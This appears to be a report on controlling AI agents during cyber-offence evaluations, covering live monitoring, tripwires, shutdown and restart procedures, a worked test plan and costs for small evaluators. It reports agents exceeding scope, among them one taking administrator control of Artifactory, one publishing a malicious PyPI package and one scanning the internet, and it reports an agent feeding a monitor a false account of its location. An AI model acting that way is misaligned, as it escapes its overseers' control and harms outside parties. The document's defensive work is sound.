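AISI has added the live monitoring that its July tests lacked. In August, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the reasoning and actions of every model connected to tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by 18 November the company said it was monitoring all such internal use. OpenAI also said the July incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

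Deciding what should raise an alarm is the difficult part. OpenAI's product filters would have flagged the ExploitGym runs as unsafe, but they would also flag honest attempts, because the agents were assigned to hack. Irregular, which has the same problem with existing monitors, says a useful monitor would need information about the design of each test.

A monitor's task would be easier if it compared each action with the written scope. The automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding product is close to such a monitor. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate activity should touch. In a hacking test, the decoy has to be outside the scope, because attacking a decoy inside it may be part of the agent's task.

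*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US guidance specifically cautions against leaving other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test. Earlier that month, METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that companies now relied almost entirely on AI for this because there was so much data.

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts as they appear, but an AI monitor can accept an agent's false account of where it is, as one of Anthropic's monitors did. A sensible division of work is to have AI read the transcripts, use simple rules to monitor the network, and send the alerts from both to a person.

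### Stopping, investigating and restarting

ASD wants testers to practise emergency shutdowns and to make sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. During a drill, an operator may find that stopping an agent leaves its background programs running, or that nobody on the night shift has permission to disconnect the range.

Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. The teams then have 30 minutes to check for a false alarm before they are expected to pause. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

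An agent could continue for an hour after detection if the two half-hours were used in full. Stopping it after an hour would have been quick enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, but too slow for the malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI, which was online for only about an hour.

A test should stop automatically when an unambiguous event occurs, such as a supposedly offline machine contacting a public address. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that links defined scenarios to responses, with mechanisms to enforce those responses. False alarms are cheap, since at AISI's average of about $10 a run, wrongly stopping a hundred runs would cost around $1,000.

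Staff have to preserve the evidence after a test stops. Deleting a machine after a single run also deletes the record of what the agent did on it, so during the run the logs should go to a separate system that the agent can't reach.

The American document also has separate practices for notifying the government, sharing information publicly, and coordinating with affected parties, the last of which the binding reporting laws do not require. It also recommends a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but this would have been little use to Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents it was fighting. A tester could make its agents identifiable by sending any permitted internet traffic through addresses publicly listed as its own.

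The American definition of an incident is also usefully broad. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, whether or not they affect an outsider. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of Artifactory in June, and that alone would have counted as an incident. A separate category covers near-misses, which are events that presented a foreseeable risk of an incident.

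Restarting deserves more caution than stopping, as OpenAI's quick resumption in July showed. Under the American practices, testers should verify and strengthen containment before resuming. According to Johnson, the practices also call for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, after being briefed on the risks.

Involving an executive makes sense for a restart, but it could be harmful for a pause if staff delay it until they reach the executive. OpenAI's plan includes deciding who may pause work, isolate systems and approve their restoration, and these can be different people.

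Anthropic and AISI both waited longer than OpenAI had in July. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic restarted outside cyber testing of its unreleased models about a month after pausing it. AISI stopped its riskiest evaluations in late July and said on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing that week, though it still had more security work to do.

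Anthropic's new rules for outside testers give it a way to prevent a repeat of the July incidents, because a lab can refuse access to a tester that won't accept them. But a signed commitment would probably not have prevented those incidents. Irregular did not know its networks were misconfigured, so it would presumably have promised in good faith to configure them properly. The lab also needs to see the results of a network test.

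### One proposed test

Suppose a contractor with twelve employees wants to test an unreleased model with its classifiers off. The contractor plans 40 runs of up to 50 million tokens each against a range of 20 machines that imitates a hotel chain's network, and the agent will need some standard software packages. The following sequence combines the two governments' advice with the testers' own changes, and no single document prescribes it.

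1. The test lead writes a two-page request. It lists the addresses in scope, the agent's tools, the token budget, the safeguards that will be off and the reason for each.
2. A colleague from outside the project writes the threat model. The colleague notices that the agent could reach the internet through the package server, so the contractor replaces it with an offline copy.
3. The contractor searches for real companies with the hotel chain's name. A technician then tries to reach an outside address from every machine on the range and with every password planted in the exercise. One machine succeeds. The technician closes the connection and repeats the whole check.
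4. The contractor practises a shutdown. The person on duty has to stop all the agents and disconnect the range without help from the test lead.
5. The contractor's head of security approves the test in writing. The lab's security chief reads the results of the checks and switches on access to the model.
6. Six hours into the second batch, an agent tries to contact a public address. The firewall blocks the attempt and an automatic rule ends the run. The person on duty stops the other agents on the range, because they may have the same opportunity.
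7. The contractor finds that a software update has restored a default network setting. It corrects the setting, checks every machine again and searches the earlier transcripts for similar attempts. The head of security and the lab's security chief then both approve a restart.

| Who | Approve the test | Stop it | Restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test lead | No | Yes | No |
| Person on duty | No | Yes | No |
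| Automatic rule | No | Yes | No |
| Contractor's head of security | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the lab's agreement |
| Lab's security chief | Yes, by granting access to the model | Yes, by cutting off access | Yes, with the contractor's agreement |

Anyone can stop the test, but restarting it requires at least two people. Although the blocked attempt harmed no one, the contractor records it as a near-miss and tells the lab, because the lab may have other contractors using the same software.

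If a lab ran this test itself, it would have to get the second signature from someone elsewhere in the company who isn't responsible for the release date. At a government institute, an official outside the evaluation team could sign. In both cases, the lab would still control access to the model, so it could stop any test that uses its own servers.

Because the lab can stop a test, it could end an evaluation that was going badly for its model and cite security as the reason. The contractor or institute should therefore record who stopped each test and why, and report the unfinished runs along with the score.

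### What each measure prevents, and the evidence

The measures do different amounts of good depending on how the agent gets out.

| Measure | Agent breaks out | Tester leaves a connection open | Agent misuses permitted access | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent layers of isolation | Strong | Strong, if both layers are checked | Weak | A block on the direct route worked at OpenAI, but a shared service got round it |
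| Checking every machine and password before the run | Weak | Strong | Weak | No published trial |
| Approved addresses only | Moderate | Strong | Moderate, since the agent may misuse an approved site | AISI had no escape reported from the evaluations that already used fine-grained controls |
| Short-lived credentials | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | Removing a shared login did not stop OpenAI's agents from communicating |
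| Clear instructions on scope | Some help | Some help | Some help | Large effects in replays by AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Live monitoring with a tested shutdown | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | AISI contained its incident about an hour after discovery |

Most of this evidence is thin. Testers have published experiments on instructions, but nearly everything they have said about isolation and monitoring comes from reviews of past incidents, usually by the organisation that had the incident. For example, OpenAI estimated that its new monitors would have caught the July attack a day early. Nobody has published the number of attempted escapes per thousand runs before and after a change.

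A few months without an incident would not show that new controls work. Irregular puts the rate of its incidents below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no incident in *n* independent runs would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after about 30,000 runs. A small evaluator might therefore need years to show that its new controls had improved on that rate. Even then, a clean record would be weak evidence if nobody was checking for incidents. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

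Attacking the controls directly shows much sooner whether they work. The American practices call for both people and AI systems to test the controls before anyone relies on them, but allow the use of AI systems only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems. OpenAI is developing automated tests of this kind with its own models. A tester that published how many planted weaknesses its team found, and how quickly its monitors noticed staged escapes, would give outsiders far better evidence than a list of new safeguards.

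NIST, NSA and CISA want more outside scrutiny, as do the critics Johnson cites. The critics ask why labs turn to small research groups such as METR instead of established security firms. METR seems the better choice for judging why a model attacked, but an ordinary network security firm is probably better at finding an open connection, and there are many more such firms.

### What compliance costs a small evaluator

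Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. That is a very large sum for OpenAI, but the same overhead would add only $80 for the contractor testing the hotel chain, whose 40 runs would cost $400 at AISI's average of $10 each.

Staff time costs much more than the model. If each run lasts ten hours and eight run at once, the contractor needs 50 hours of supervision. At $60 an hour, the professional wage used in the university trial, supervision costs $3,000, more than seven times as much as the model. Threat modelling, checking 20 machines and practising a shutdown might take one person another week, though the contractor could reuse much of this work on the next test.

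Round-the-clock cover is harder still. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week requires more than four full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays. OpenAI can easily provide that many, but they would be over a third of the twelve-person contractor's staff.

The contractor could instead run agents only while somebody is at work. An agent acts only when the tester's software sends the model another prompt, so the software can suspend a long run overnight. The software would also have to freeze the range, since one of Anthropic's models began scanning the internet after its target was switched off. Labs typically allow Irregular 48 to 72 hours, which would be far too short if runs were suspended, so the labs would bear part of the burden as delays.

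Free tools reduce the cost. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* offers software for running agents in isolated environments. AISI has also released Transect, an open-source program that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. Someone still has to configure these tools properly, and AISI had an incident despite having written a sandboxing toolkit.

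Having several sets of rules could add to the cost. A small firm may soon face the Australian and American guidance, Anthropic's conditions, and whatever other labs require. Irregular has promised a white paper on best practice, including standards for internet access. In October, AISI set out how it would work with industry on technical practices. If the labs agreed to accept one set of checks, a contractor could complete them once and show the results to each customer.

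Without such an agreement, the expense could push small evaluators out and leave the labs even more exposed to one contractor's mistakes. A lab could help by paying for the extra supervision or by running the small firm's tasks on a network that already meets the rules. ASD's focus on higher-risk testing also allows lighter controls for lower-risk tests. For example, a firm doesn't need overnight supervision to test a model that is already on sale, with its classifiers on and no network connection.
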